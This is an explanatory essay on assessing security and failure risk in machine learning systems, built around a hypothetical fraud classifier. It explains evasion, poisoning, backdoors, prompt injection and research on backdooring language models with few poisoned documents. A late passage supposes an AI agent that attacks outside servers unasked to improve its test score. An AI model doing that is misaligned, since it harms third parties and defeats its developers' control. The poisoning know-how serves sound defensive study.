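# Security risk assessment in the design of machine learning systems

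## Machine learning systems and how they are attacked

In machine learning, a program works out its rules from examples, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to catch fraud, mail providers to filter spam and hospitals to read scans. Machine learning systems have the weaknesses of all software. They also have a weakness of their own, because their behaviour depends on data, and much of that data comes from people outside the organisation, some of whom may want the system to make mistakes.

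A team that designs a machine learning system has to judge both security risk, which is the risk of harm that somebody causes on purpose, and failure risk, which is the risk of harm from error, chance or changed conditions. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or predicts, and of defences against them. One such attack is evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Early research on evasion dealt with spam filters (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*). Much of the field's later growth came from image recognition, and Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that its techniques do not carry over easily to other applications. This matters for risk assessment because some of the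 standard formulas contain assumptions about images.

### The stages of a fraud classifier

In a hypothetical example, a payment company handles 1,000,000 card payments a week, of which about 1,000 are fraudulent. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, receives each payment as a list of numbers called features: the amount, the hour, the country of the shop, and how much the purchase differs from the card's usual spending. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks every payment that scores above 0.9. This stops about 700 frauds a week, along with some honest payments. The other 300 frauds go through, and the cardholders dispute them when they read their statements.

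Those disputes are also the company's main source of labels, the correct answers the model learns from. The company waits six weeks, marks each disputed payment as fraud and treats the undisputed ones as honest. Every Sunday its engineers train a new model on the latest twelve weeks of labelled payments.

| Stage | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The payment system records each payment and its features | Anyone who pays by card; shops; outside data suppliers; staff with access to the database |
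| Labelling | Disputes turn into fraud labels; analysts label the blocked payments by hand | Cardholders; shops that contest a dispute; the analysts |
| Training | Engineers fit the model to the labelled payments | Engineers; the makers of the software libraries they use |
| Testing | Engineers measure errors on payments they kept out of training | Engineers, and everyone who influenced the labels of the test payments |
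| Deployment | The model scores live payments | Anyone who can attempt a payment |
| Retraining | The cycle repeats with newer data | Everyone who can influence collection or labelling |

Outsiders appear in most of the rows. In the testing row, if the test payments get their labels from the same disputes as the training payments, a person who distorts the labels also distorts the test. This matters because engineers tend to think of the test as an independent check.

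Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes a similar sequence of stages and identifies opportunities for poisoning at nearly all of them. Poisoning is tampering with training data, or with the model during training, to change what the model learns. Google distinguishes direct poisoning, which alters the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, which contaminates a source the dataset draws from. An analyst who deliberately mislabels blocked payments is poisoning the dataset directly. A cardholder can poison it indirectly, without access to the company's computers, by disputing a purchase she really made. The primer mainly advises keeping records of where each dataset came from and what the developers did to it, so that a team that discovers tampering can find the affected models.

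Retraining on user input can go wrong quickly. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that retrained itself on its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. The payment company's process is slower, with a weekly cycle and a six-week wait. Some delay is unavoidable in this business, but card issuers limit it by setting a deadline for chargebacks, the payment reversals that follow a dispute (*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, 2021).

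Attacks often do their damage at a different stage from the one where the attacker acts. Bieringer and colleagues draw each attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step where the attack takes effect. The arrow for false disputes starts at labelling and ends in wrong decisions about live payments some weeks later. An evasion attack both starts and takes effect in deployment.

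### Evasion

Take a fraudulent payment x whose correct label y is "fraud", and let f be the trained classifier. The loss L is a number that grows as the output f(x) moves away from the correct answer. During training the engineers adjusted the model to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the model as it is and looks for a change δ to the payment that makes the loss large:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

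Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. The attacker starts from x, works out which small change to the features would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, brings the total change back within ε if it has exceeded it, and repeats until the score falls below the blocking threshold. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate the best direction. In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to infer the direction from many attempts. Cases in between, such as knowing the features but not the model, are called grey-box.

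The way the size of a change is measured matters greatly. Common measures are the number of features changed, the largest change to any single feature, and the straight-line distance between the old and new payment. Suppose the classifier computes its score from a weighted sum of 100 features in comparable units, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. If the attacker may shift every feature by at most 0.1, these small changes can together move the sum by up to 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5, which could be enough to turn a confident "fraud" into "honest". If the attacker controls only two features, the same limit allows a movement of just 0.1, and moving the sum by 5 would require shifting both features by 5, fifty times the limit.

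Fraud looks more like the two-feature case. Lunghi and colleagues describe a 2020 study of bank fraud by Carminati and others that identified only two features an attacker can change freely, the time and the amount. Other features depend on the card's history, and some, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular terminal, cannot be seen by fraudsters or customers.

On the other hand, the fraudster doesn't have to keep the changes small. In image recognition, ε is kept small so that a person looking at the altered picture notices nothing, but no one compares a fraudulent payment with an "original". A thief who planned to spend 900 euros at night can spend 60 at noon instead, as long as the payment is valid and still worth making. A more fitting condition than ‖δ‖ ≤ ε would be that x + δ belongs to the set of payments that this thief can make with this card and still find worthwhile.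 A limit similar to the one for images can apply when people review the cases. Lunghi and colleagues also describe work on insurance fraud in which the altered claims had to escape the notice of investigators.

A robustness test with a small ε can therefore mislead, because it misses large changes that are easy to make and counts changes to features that no fraudster can alter. In practice, fraudsters are limited mostly by cost. Every experiment on the live system uses up a stolen card or risks it. An approved payment is weak evidence of success, because an investigator may block the card later. The company also retrains its model, which makes what the attacker learned about the old one outdated. Lunghi and colleagues note that a large enough supply of cards would remove most of these obstacles, but they leave open the question that determines the size of the risk: "How many cards do attackers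 need to pose a realistic threat?"

### Poisoning, false disputes and backdoors

Evasion targets a fixed model, whereas in poisoning the attacker's data change the model, and the changed model determines whether the attack worked. Researchers therefore write poisoning as a two-level problem. Let D be the company's clean data, P the attacker's data, and θ the model's internal settings, which are determined by training.

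Attacker: choose P, within what the attacker can afford, to maximise A(θ*)

Developer: θ* = the settings θ that minimise the total loss on D and P together

A is the attacker's measure of success, for instance the number of later frauds that pass. The attacker picks P, the developer trains on D and P without knowing which is which, and the attacker learns the score only after that. To compare two candidate versions of P properly, an attacker would have to train the company's model twice. Without the company's data and code, the attacker can at best guess or use a home-made copy of the model, and a trial on the real system takes weeks.

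False disputes are the simplest form of this attack on the example company. They leave the payment unchanged but switch its label from honest to fraud, which researchers call label flipping. Suppose a group of account holders files 30 false disputes a week. The disputed payments are only 0.003% of the company's payments but about 3% of its fraud labels, because fraud is so rare. If all 30 concern one small shop with 200 payments a week, 15% of that shop's payments now carry a fraud label, and a retrained classifier may well learn to treat the shop's honest customers as suspects. The reverse is also possible, because a fraudulent payment that nobody disputes enters the training data as honest.

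Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning a lesser threat to fraud detection than evasion. They argue that production systems process so many transactions each day that even several fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough of them. They later qualify this, since retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate weight. They support neither point with an experiment. The arithmetic above suggests another reason for caution about the volume argument, because the share that matters may be that of a rare class or a single shop, which a small number of transactions can change substantially. People who dispute purchases they made also contaminate the labels, though most of them presumably want their money back and have never thought about the classifier.

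Weekly retraining keeps the classifier useful as shopping habits and fraud change, a process called concept drift, but an attacker can imitate that drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes poisoned examples that appear to come from a new, real pattern, so that the model adapts to something false. These examples can also slow the model's adaptation to a real change, and an attacker can time them to coincide with one. A separate drift detector can warn the team when incoming data no longer resemble the training data, but it does not fully solve the problem. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines such detectors alongside malware classifiers and reports that attacks on the classifier work differently against the detector,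 so a team that adds a detector also needs to assess it.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In the two-level formula, A then has two parts, failure when the trigger is present and unchanged performance when it is absent. Backdoors are hard to detect with ordinary test data, which do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one. In the payment company, the trigger might be a rare combination of feature values that makes the classifier approve any payment with that combination. To plant the backdoor through disputes alone, an attacker would need many such payments and control over their labels. Teams that start from a model somebody else trained face another risk. Google warns that such a model may already contain a backdoor and pass it on to every model built from it.

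### How much poison a language model needs

For years researchers expressed the amount of training data an attacker must control as a percentage. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned documents better describes the results for language models, which learn to continue text from very large collections of documents.

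The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the output, roughly how improbable its words are, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means the text has visibly degraded.

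The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was about the same across sizes, even though the share fell by a factor of more than twenty.

Two further sets of experiments support this finding. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model for its task, to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. As they increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in whether the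 attack worked.

The study has considerable limits. Its main experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters and a backdoor that is easy to learn. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from the first round of training survive the later rounds that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, adds that the number of documents was never the attacker's main problem, because getting any chosen document into the training set is harder. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer.

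Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answer some of the open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, put them through the later rounds of training with clean data, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run a harmful command, survived. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. That 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. A backdoor that triggers a harmful action and survives later training therefore seems to need far more poison than one that produces gibberish. Because all three model sizes were trained on the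 same amount of text, the results do not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this kind of backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow.

The results apply even less directly to the payment company. Its classifier is a much smaller model that learns from tables of numbers, and these experiments do not imply that 250 false disputes would plant a backdoor in it. They do undermine the assumption that a tiny share of the training data must pose a tiny risk. They also draw attention to who can add training data, and here the company is more exposed than the developer of a language model. An outsider who wants to influence a language model has to hope that a particular page ends up in the training set, whereas any cardholder can try to influence the payment company's classifier by filing a false dispute.

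### Extraction, membership inference and prompt injection

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a model from its outputs. The attacker must be able to send many inputs and see the outputs, but needs no access to the training data or the code. The loss may be commercial if the model was expensive to build. For a fraud classifier, the greater worry is that an attacker can practise evasion on the copy in private, and inputs that fool the copy will often fool the original. Limits on how often a card can be used, and on how much each output reveals, make extraction harder.

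Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker needs all or most of the record and access to the model's output for it. The attack harms privacy. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. The payment company's training data cover all its customers, so membership reveals little beyond the fact that somebody made a particular payment. Outsiders also see only an approval or a refusal, which gives them less information than a precise score would.

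In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker needs a way to get text in front of the model, such as an e-mail or a web page, and gains most where the model can take actions or make decisions. The attack works because current language models enforce no security boundary between the operator's instructions and the untrusted text in the same prompt, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre warns that the problem may never go away entirely and advises defenders to concentrate on limiting its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

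The example classifier takes in numbers and has no prompt to inject. If the company had a language model read customers' written explanations and propose a label, however, an attacker could put instructions in any dispute form. The design around the model can reduce this risk. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a language model that classifies network traffic by looking up similar past cases. Injected instructions changed the label in 35 to 55% of attempts when the model consulted a single past case, and in 0.6 to 2.4% when it consulted several. The study is small, and even without an attack the system was a much weaker classifier than a conventional one on the same queries, so the difference between the two setups is more useful than the exact rates.

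### Identify, estimate, decide

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, provides a common vocabulary for attacks. To assess risk, a team still has to work out which of these attacks concern its own system, and how much. Risk assessments in any field consist of three basic steps.

The team first identifies what could happen. For attacks, it writes a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. An entry that only names "poisoning" is too vague to be useful. The team can examine a more specific entry, such as "A shop owner recruits account holders to dispute purchases at a competitor's shop, through the ordinary form and with no knowledge of the model." General threat lists such as STRIDE, which sorts attacks on software into six kinds, help the team notice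 threats it would otherwise overlook.

The next step is to estimate the likelihood of the harmful event in a stated period and its impact if it happens. For the false disputes, impact is easier to estimate. The engineers can add invented disputes to a copy of last month's data, retrain the model, and count how many honest payments the new version blocks. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on whether anyone has a motive and whether they have an easier way to get what they want. Attacks are also harder to predict than accidents because an attacker can choose when to act and which weakness to exploit.

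The team then decides whether to reduce the risk, pass it on (to an insurer, for example), accept it, or give up the feature that creates it. Lunghi and colleagues describe the consequences of misjudging the threat. A company that underestimates it goes without defences and stays open to the first effective attack. One that overestimates it suffers daily losses, because making a model more robust usually reduces its accuracy, which means more false alarms or more missed frauds. The payment company might reasonably choose to cheaply cap the influence of any one shop's disputes on a week's training, and not to defend against membership inference.

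## Why attacks and accidental failures need different estimates

A team can usually estimate the likelihood of an accidental error by counting past errors and assuming that the near future will be similar. This method rarely works for attacks, because attackers choose their timing and their target. Some practitioners confuse the two kinds of risk, which is easy to do when a single error rate is given for the model.

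### Sorting failures by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides the failures of machine learning systems into intentional and unintentional ones. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to make the system misclassify something or to extract private training data or the model itself. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven intentional failure modes and six unintentional ones.

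Most intentional failures are attacks of the kinds described above, and published research has examples of them. In a poisoning experiment on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, adding malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Other researchers copied a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. A street-sign classifier with a backdoor read stop signs as speed limits only when they carried a special sticker.

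The unintentional list begins with reward hacking, in which a system that learns by trial and error finds a way to score well that its designers did not want. It also includes distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. Software agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. Fog or a change in brightness can cause errors in image recognition. A team can also test the wrong thing, for example by preparing a car for tampered stop signs but forgetting that wind knocks signs over. At the payment company, this list would include a holiday season in which honest customers suddenly buy expensive gifts abroad, while false disputes would belong on the intentional list.

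Siva Kumar and colleagues also record whether each attack breaks an access rule in the traditional sense, and seven of the eleven do not. In these seven, the attacker sends queries or data just as any user would, for example by submitting a false dispute through the ordinary form. A company that estimates likelihood by counting past attacks in its records of break-ins will therefore miss them.

### Flaws without an attacker

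The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security research group, starts from a system's design rather than the attacker. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divide a generic system into nine components and list 78 risks. They describe their top ten as a mixture of deliberate attacks and flaws that well-meaning engineers built in, and they consider both equally valid as security risks. One of the ten is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overfitted model is also particularly easy to attack.

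In the slides for a later talk, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), McGraw objects to the term "adversarial machine learning" because it implies an attacker. He argues that some security risks exist without one and that insecure systems invite attacks. He is criticising the field's name, not Microsoft's list, but the objection applies to any scheme that sorts failures by intent.

The disagreement is partly about words. If security risk means harm that somebody causes on purpose, an overfitted model is a weakness that makes such harm more likely, but not yet a security risk. The Berryville approach has a practical advantage, since engineers can find and repair a weakness during design, before they know who might exploit it. It is less suited to estimation. A review in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* notes that the 78 risks mix things attackers could do, things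 that could go wrong, and the effects of things going wrong. These do not all have a likelihood in the same sense. For example, a team can ask how likely a thief is to use the model's overfitting to get 50 payments approved by June, but overfitting itself has no probability per year.

### Average errors and errors someone looks for

Suppose the payment company replaces its classifier, which lets 30% of fraudulent payments through, with a much better one. The engineers test it on 1,000 known frauds that they kept out of training, and it misses 20. They estimate a miss rate of 2%, though sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%.

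This is a reasonable estimate of failure risk if next month's payments resemble the test payments, but often they don't. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that accuracy on held-out data assumes identical conditions in training and in use, so test accuracy can mislead even without an attack. More recent and more varied test data would reduce that problem.

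They would not do much about a thief who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The thief therefore finds at least one miss with probability

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

and passes even odds at the 35th attempt. Against the old classifier, ten attempts would give a 97% chance.

The thief can then use the discovery again. Suppose 200 more payments like it go through in a week that would otherwise have had 1,000 frauds and 20 misses. The company now misses 220 of 1,200 frauds, or 18%, although the model is the same and its miss rate on the test set is still 2%. Because the company waits six weeks before it labels payments, the new frauds will not affect the classifier until then, unless someone in the fraud team notices the disputes earlier.

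The 87% depends on assumptions that real thieves and real classifiers violate in both directions:

| Change to the assumptions | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| No change: 100 independent attempts at 2% each | 87% |
| The thief repeats one identical payment and always gets the same answer | 2% |
| Half of the thieves make payments that the classifier always catches, and the other half face a miss rate of 4% | 49% on average |
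| The company blocks the card after five refusals, and the thief has no other card | 10% |
| The thief learns from refusals and moves to payments with a miss rate of 5% | 99% |
| The true miss rate is 3%, because some victims never dispute the payment and the test leaves those frauds out | 95% |

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions because errors usually cluster in certain kinds of payment. Clustering protects the company from a thief who keeps making a kind of payment on which the system rarely errs, but it helps a thief who tries different kinds, since once a payment succeeds, similar ones are likely to succeed too.

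Limiting the number of attempts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report on attacks they developed against machine learning products with millions of users. Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the team recommends that a system stop responding after several wrong inputs. For the payment company, the risk then depends on how many cards a thief has, because 20 cards with five attempts each again allow 100 attempts. If the thief has built a good copy of the classifier, most of the searching can be done in private, and the number of attempts on the live system is a poor guide to the risk.

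In fraud detection, the 2% already measures performance against thieves, because a thief made every fraudulent payment in the test set. But those payments are from past months, and most of the thieves were probably just spending money on a stolen card, not studying the classifier.

### Why a larger test does not solve this

More random testing makes the estimate of an average more precise, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker who can work out where the failure lies needs far fewer trials. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators search for the worst case themselves.

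Averaging a defence's results over many attacks can hide its weakness to one of them. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019) examines a platform that compared defences by their average performance against many attacks. One defence ranked highest on the CIFAR-10 image collection, although actual attacks had already shown it to be weaker than an alternative by every measure of distortion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence A stops 99% of the attempts with each of two attacks but only 10% with a third, while defence B stops 60% with all three. A has the better average, 69% against 60%, but an attacker who knows these rates will use the third attack, which succeeds 90% of the time against A and 40% of the time against B.

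The usual robustness score for image classifiers is also an average. Evaluators take random examples, make the most damaging small change they can find to each, and measure how often the model then fails. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that this is an expectation over ordinary data, not a worst-case guarantee. Evaluators search for the worst change but not the worst starting image, and a real attacker can usually choose both.

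### Adaptation, past frequency and combined safeguards

If engineers correct the classifier's mistakes on late-night petrol purchases, honest customers will not change their habits to bring the mistakes back, but thieves may well look for another gap. Evtimov and colleagues criticise fixed benchmarks in security because using them means assuming that an attacker's abilities never change, and because attackers who knew how a defence worked have repeatedly beaten defences with high scores. By 2018, three follow-up studies had shown 18 proposed defences to be less robust than first reported, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A defence that would have halved last month's losses may therefore achieve much less once thieves adapt to it.

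History is also a weaker guide to attacks than to accidental failures. Suppose the company has run its classifier for three years without discovering a poisoning attack. Even if the chance of an attack were the same every year, this would be weak evidence that the chance is low. With a yearly chance of 63%, three years without an attack would still happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The chance is also unlikely to stay the same, because a published attack method or a new way to profit from false disputes can raise it within days. And attacks may have gone undiscovered because nobody was looking for them.

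The same caution applies when safeguards are combined. Two checks that each miss 2% of frauds would together miss 0.04% if their errors were independent. Independence is doubtful even for accidents, because two models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker can also search for payments that pass both checks. If half of the payments that fool the first check also fool the second, a thief who has beaten the first has a 50% chance of beating the second, rather than the 2% that independence would imply. Poisoning can corrupt both checks if they learn from the same dispute labels.

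Many of the weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found were in the code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it received data they were not built to handle. Improving each model's accuracy did not fix this, so an estimate has to cover the whole chain.

### One weakness, two kinds of risk

The same weakness often creates both failure risk and security risk. Wind or a vandal can knock down a stop sign, and a self-driving car that relies on seeing it is at risk either way. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* uses this example against defences that only address subtle changes to a sign, since knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and already happens. A car that can handle a missing sign is safer in both situations, but the two likelihoods still need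 separate estimates because storms have a known frequency in a given city and vandals who want to cause crashes do not.

Retraining exposes the fraud classifier to both accidental failure and attack. McGraw and colleagues warn that a system that keeps learning may drift from its purpose by itself, and that a clever attacker can also cause this drift. The payment company can estimate the risk of accidental drift by replaying past data. To estimate the risk of an attack, it needs to know how much of the data one group of people can influence.

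### When drift and poisoning look alike

A team can sort events by intent only if it can tell afterwards which were attacks and which were accidents. Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment in AI System Engineering*, write that researchers can examine a weakness to attack in isolation in the laboratory, but that in practice such weaknesses are commonly intertwined with other risks, including drift in the data. Other work and some arithmetic suggest that drift can conceal attacks, though Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues do not claim this.

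Drift can change the mix of payments, as when customers start to shop at new hours. It can also change the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent, and a monitor that tracks only the features cannot detect this if the mix of payments stays the same. Solozobov (2026) tested this in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* on about 590,000 card transactions, with labels that arrived 30 to 180 days late. The monitoring caught every case in which the features shifted and none in which only their relation to fraud changed. The paper is a single-author preprint and the drift was artificial, but the negative result follows from the set-up and does not depend much on the dataset. Thieves who imitate honest payments produce this second kind of change, and the company then has to wait for customers to dispute the charges before it can detect the change.

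Disputes are ambiguous too. The company receives about 300 a week, and chance alone moves that number by about 17 (the square root of 300) in a typical week. If a group spreads 30 false disputes over many shops, nobody would notice in a busy season, since a rise of 30 or more would happen by chance in about one week out of 24. If the group directs all 30 at one small shop, the jump is obvious, but a theft of the shop's card data or a batch of faulty goods could produce the same jump. Investigators cannot tell these causes apart from the features and labels alone, but they might be able to with delivery records, or by discovering that the complaining accounts all opened in the same week.

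Automatic drift alarms offer limited help in identifying attacks. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a drift detector on a model for network traffic under simulated poisoning. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning, and the study warns against treating drift as proof of an attack. Common detectors can also be misled. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, their statistical tests react to any disturbance in the data and have no protection against poisoning.

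If a company attributes every unexplained jump in errors to drift, it will overestimate its risk of accidental failure and underestimate its security risk, and the next year's assessment will use those records as evidence. A separate category for unexplained events would make the records more accurate.

### An AI agent that attacks without instructions

An AI agent that breaks into outside systems without being asked fits neither class well. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills, and the agent attacks another company's servers to get a better score. For the developer, this resembles an unintentional failure because no person intended the break-in, and the nearest entry in Microsoft's list is reward hacking. But the other company faces an intruder that looks for weaknesses, as in any deliberate attack. The developer can't estimate this risk from the agent's error rate on ordinary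 tasks, because an agent that searches for a way around an obstacle can find rare weaknesses just as a human attacker can.

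## What development teams know and which risks they put first

A team that has never heard of poisoning is unlikely to list it as a risk, even if it plans carefully for drift and bad data. In a 2019 survey by the technology publisher O'Reilly, 73% of respondents did not check for security vulnerabilities, while 55% took steps against unexpected outcomes. These shares add up to 128%, so if they describe the same people, at least 28% of them prepared for failures but not for attacks.

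The comparison is imperfect because an attack can also cause an unexpected outcome, and some respondents may have left security to their IT department. The figures also don't show whether respondents had considered attacks and thought them unlikely, or had never considered them. Later studies looked more closely at what practitioners know about attacks and how they judge them, mostly with small groups of volunteers.

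### How many practitioners knew of the attacks

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) report on an online survey that they ran from July to October 2020 and advertised on social media and in machine learning groups. After removing students, they had complete answers from 83 practitioners. The participants read short explanations of four attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion (querying a model to extract information about its training data) and impersonation (imitating a person's data record, for example to gain access in that person's name). For each attack, they said whether they had protected a system against it, only knew of it, or did not know it.

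About 20 respondents, or 24%, had never heard of any of the four attacks. More than half knew each attack, and the differences between attacks were small enough to be due to chance. According to the wording of the questionnaire, only 10 to 20% had put protection against a given attack in place, but the text of the paper describes this group as people who had implemented the attack itself, for instance to test a defence.

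With 83 participants, sampling error alone gives the 24% a range of about 15% to 33%. Self-selection probably makes the figure too low. Only about 6% of the 1,471 people who followed the link finished the questionnaire, and because its focus on security and privacy was stated in the introduction, people interested in the subject were more likely to continue. Some may also have claimed to know an attack after reading the explanation next to it. On the other hand, more than half of the participants did academic research at least part of the time and may have had no deployed system to protect. One of them had never thought about security, mainly because the systems were for research, not production.

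Boenisch and colleagues also conclude that awareness was relatively low on average, based partly on a score that cannot support that conclusion. The score combines answers about the four attacks and nine protective techniques, from access control to computing on encrypted data. The team rescaled it so that the least aware participant received 0 and the most aware received 1, and the median was 0.39. Both ends of this scale depend on who took part, so a much better informed group could have the same median. The 24% is therefore stronger evidence of a lack of knowledge.

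The score is more useful for comparing participants with each other. It was higher among people with more years of experience in machine learning (a rank correlation of 0.36) and among those who built their own models or tools. Academic degrees made no clear difference. People who worked with data about individuals did not score significantly higher than the rest, although attacks on privacy concern them most.

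In the same survey, 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important. The importance they gave to security had almost no correlation (0.07) with their scores for awareness of attacks and defences. A manager who asks engineers whether they take security seriously will therefore learn little about what they know.

### Attacks on models and ordinary IT security

People who recognise an attack's name may still confuse it with other threats. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups for about 40 minutes each. Each participant described one of their projects, drew its stages on a digital whiteboard and discussed where somebody might attack it. The interviewers presented specific attacks only afterwards, and asked how these would work in the participant's project.

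In many interviews, participants mixed threats to the model with threats to the computers around it. A participant might start a sentence with evasion and end it with cryptographic keys. Bieringer and colleagues judged that most participants did not understand the subject clearly enough to secure a system in production, and more than a third of participants felt unsure about it. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire about their background, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but only six had attended any on security.

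The confusion matters because the attacks need different defences. Encryption and access limits would protect the payment company's stored labels, but they would not stop a false dispute. An engineer who counts encryption as protection against all poisoning will underestimate the likelihood of false disputes.

The participants tended to describe a whole workflow, sometimes with several models in it, whereas academic work usually studies one model in isolation. The wider view is better for risk assessment because an attacker can also exploit the code between the models, as Evtimov and colleagues found in commercial products.

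Fifteen interviews can show how practitioners confuse these threats, but not how common the confusion is. All the participants worked in firms with fewer than 200 employees, and two multinationals refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Nine of the 14 participants had a doctorate. The interviews are also old. The paper dates them to 2019, but the year is probably a mistake, because the paper says the COVID-19 pandemic forced the team to hold them online.

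### What comes before security

Bieringer and colleagues also asked participants which goals were on their company's checklist for machine learning projects. Of the 14 who answered, 13 listed performance, seven privacy, six explainability, six security, and four fairness. A performance goal covers only part of the risk of failure, because a model can score well on average and still fail badly when conditions change. These companies may have neglected some accidental failures too, but most had a performance goal, which would require them to measure errors.

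Boenisch and colleagues write that functionality is still the most important factor in designing models. They base this claim on earlier research, as their own survey did not ask participants to rank functionality against security. In part of that research, computer science students writing code to store passwords considered functionality before security. Machine learning teams may well do the same, but the student research is indirect evidence of it.

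Practitioners may also expect security measures to make their models work less well. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals about security in machine learning, and about two thirds of them thought that security practices would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. A team that expects to lose accuracy has a reason to postpone security work, whether or not a particular safeguard would cause the loss. For example, the payment company might lose little accuracy by capping the influence of any one shop's disputes, and it could measure the effect on old data before deciding.

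Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed a larger group for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They sent an anonymous questionnaire to their own contacts and to members of online communities, and 139 people completed it. About 130 of them wrote down the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI, before the questionnaire mentioned any attack.

Attacks on machine learning came up 21 times. Data problems, such as leaks and the safe sharing of sensitive records, came up 52 times. Security problems unrelated to machine learning, such as access control and vulnerable software libraries, came up 35 times. Organisational matters came up 20 times, privacy 16 times, and problems that need no attacker, such as drift, ten times. The last count is a poor measure of failure risk, because the question was about security. The answers about data problems were often too vague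 to classify further, and some may have referred to poisoning.

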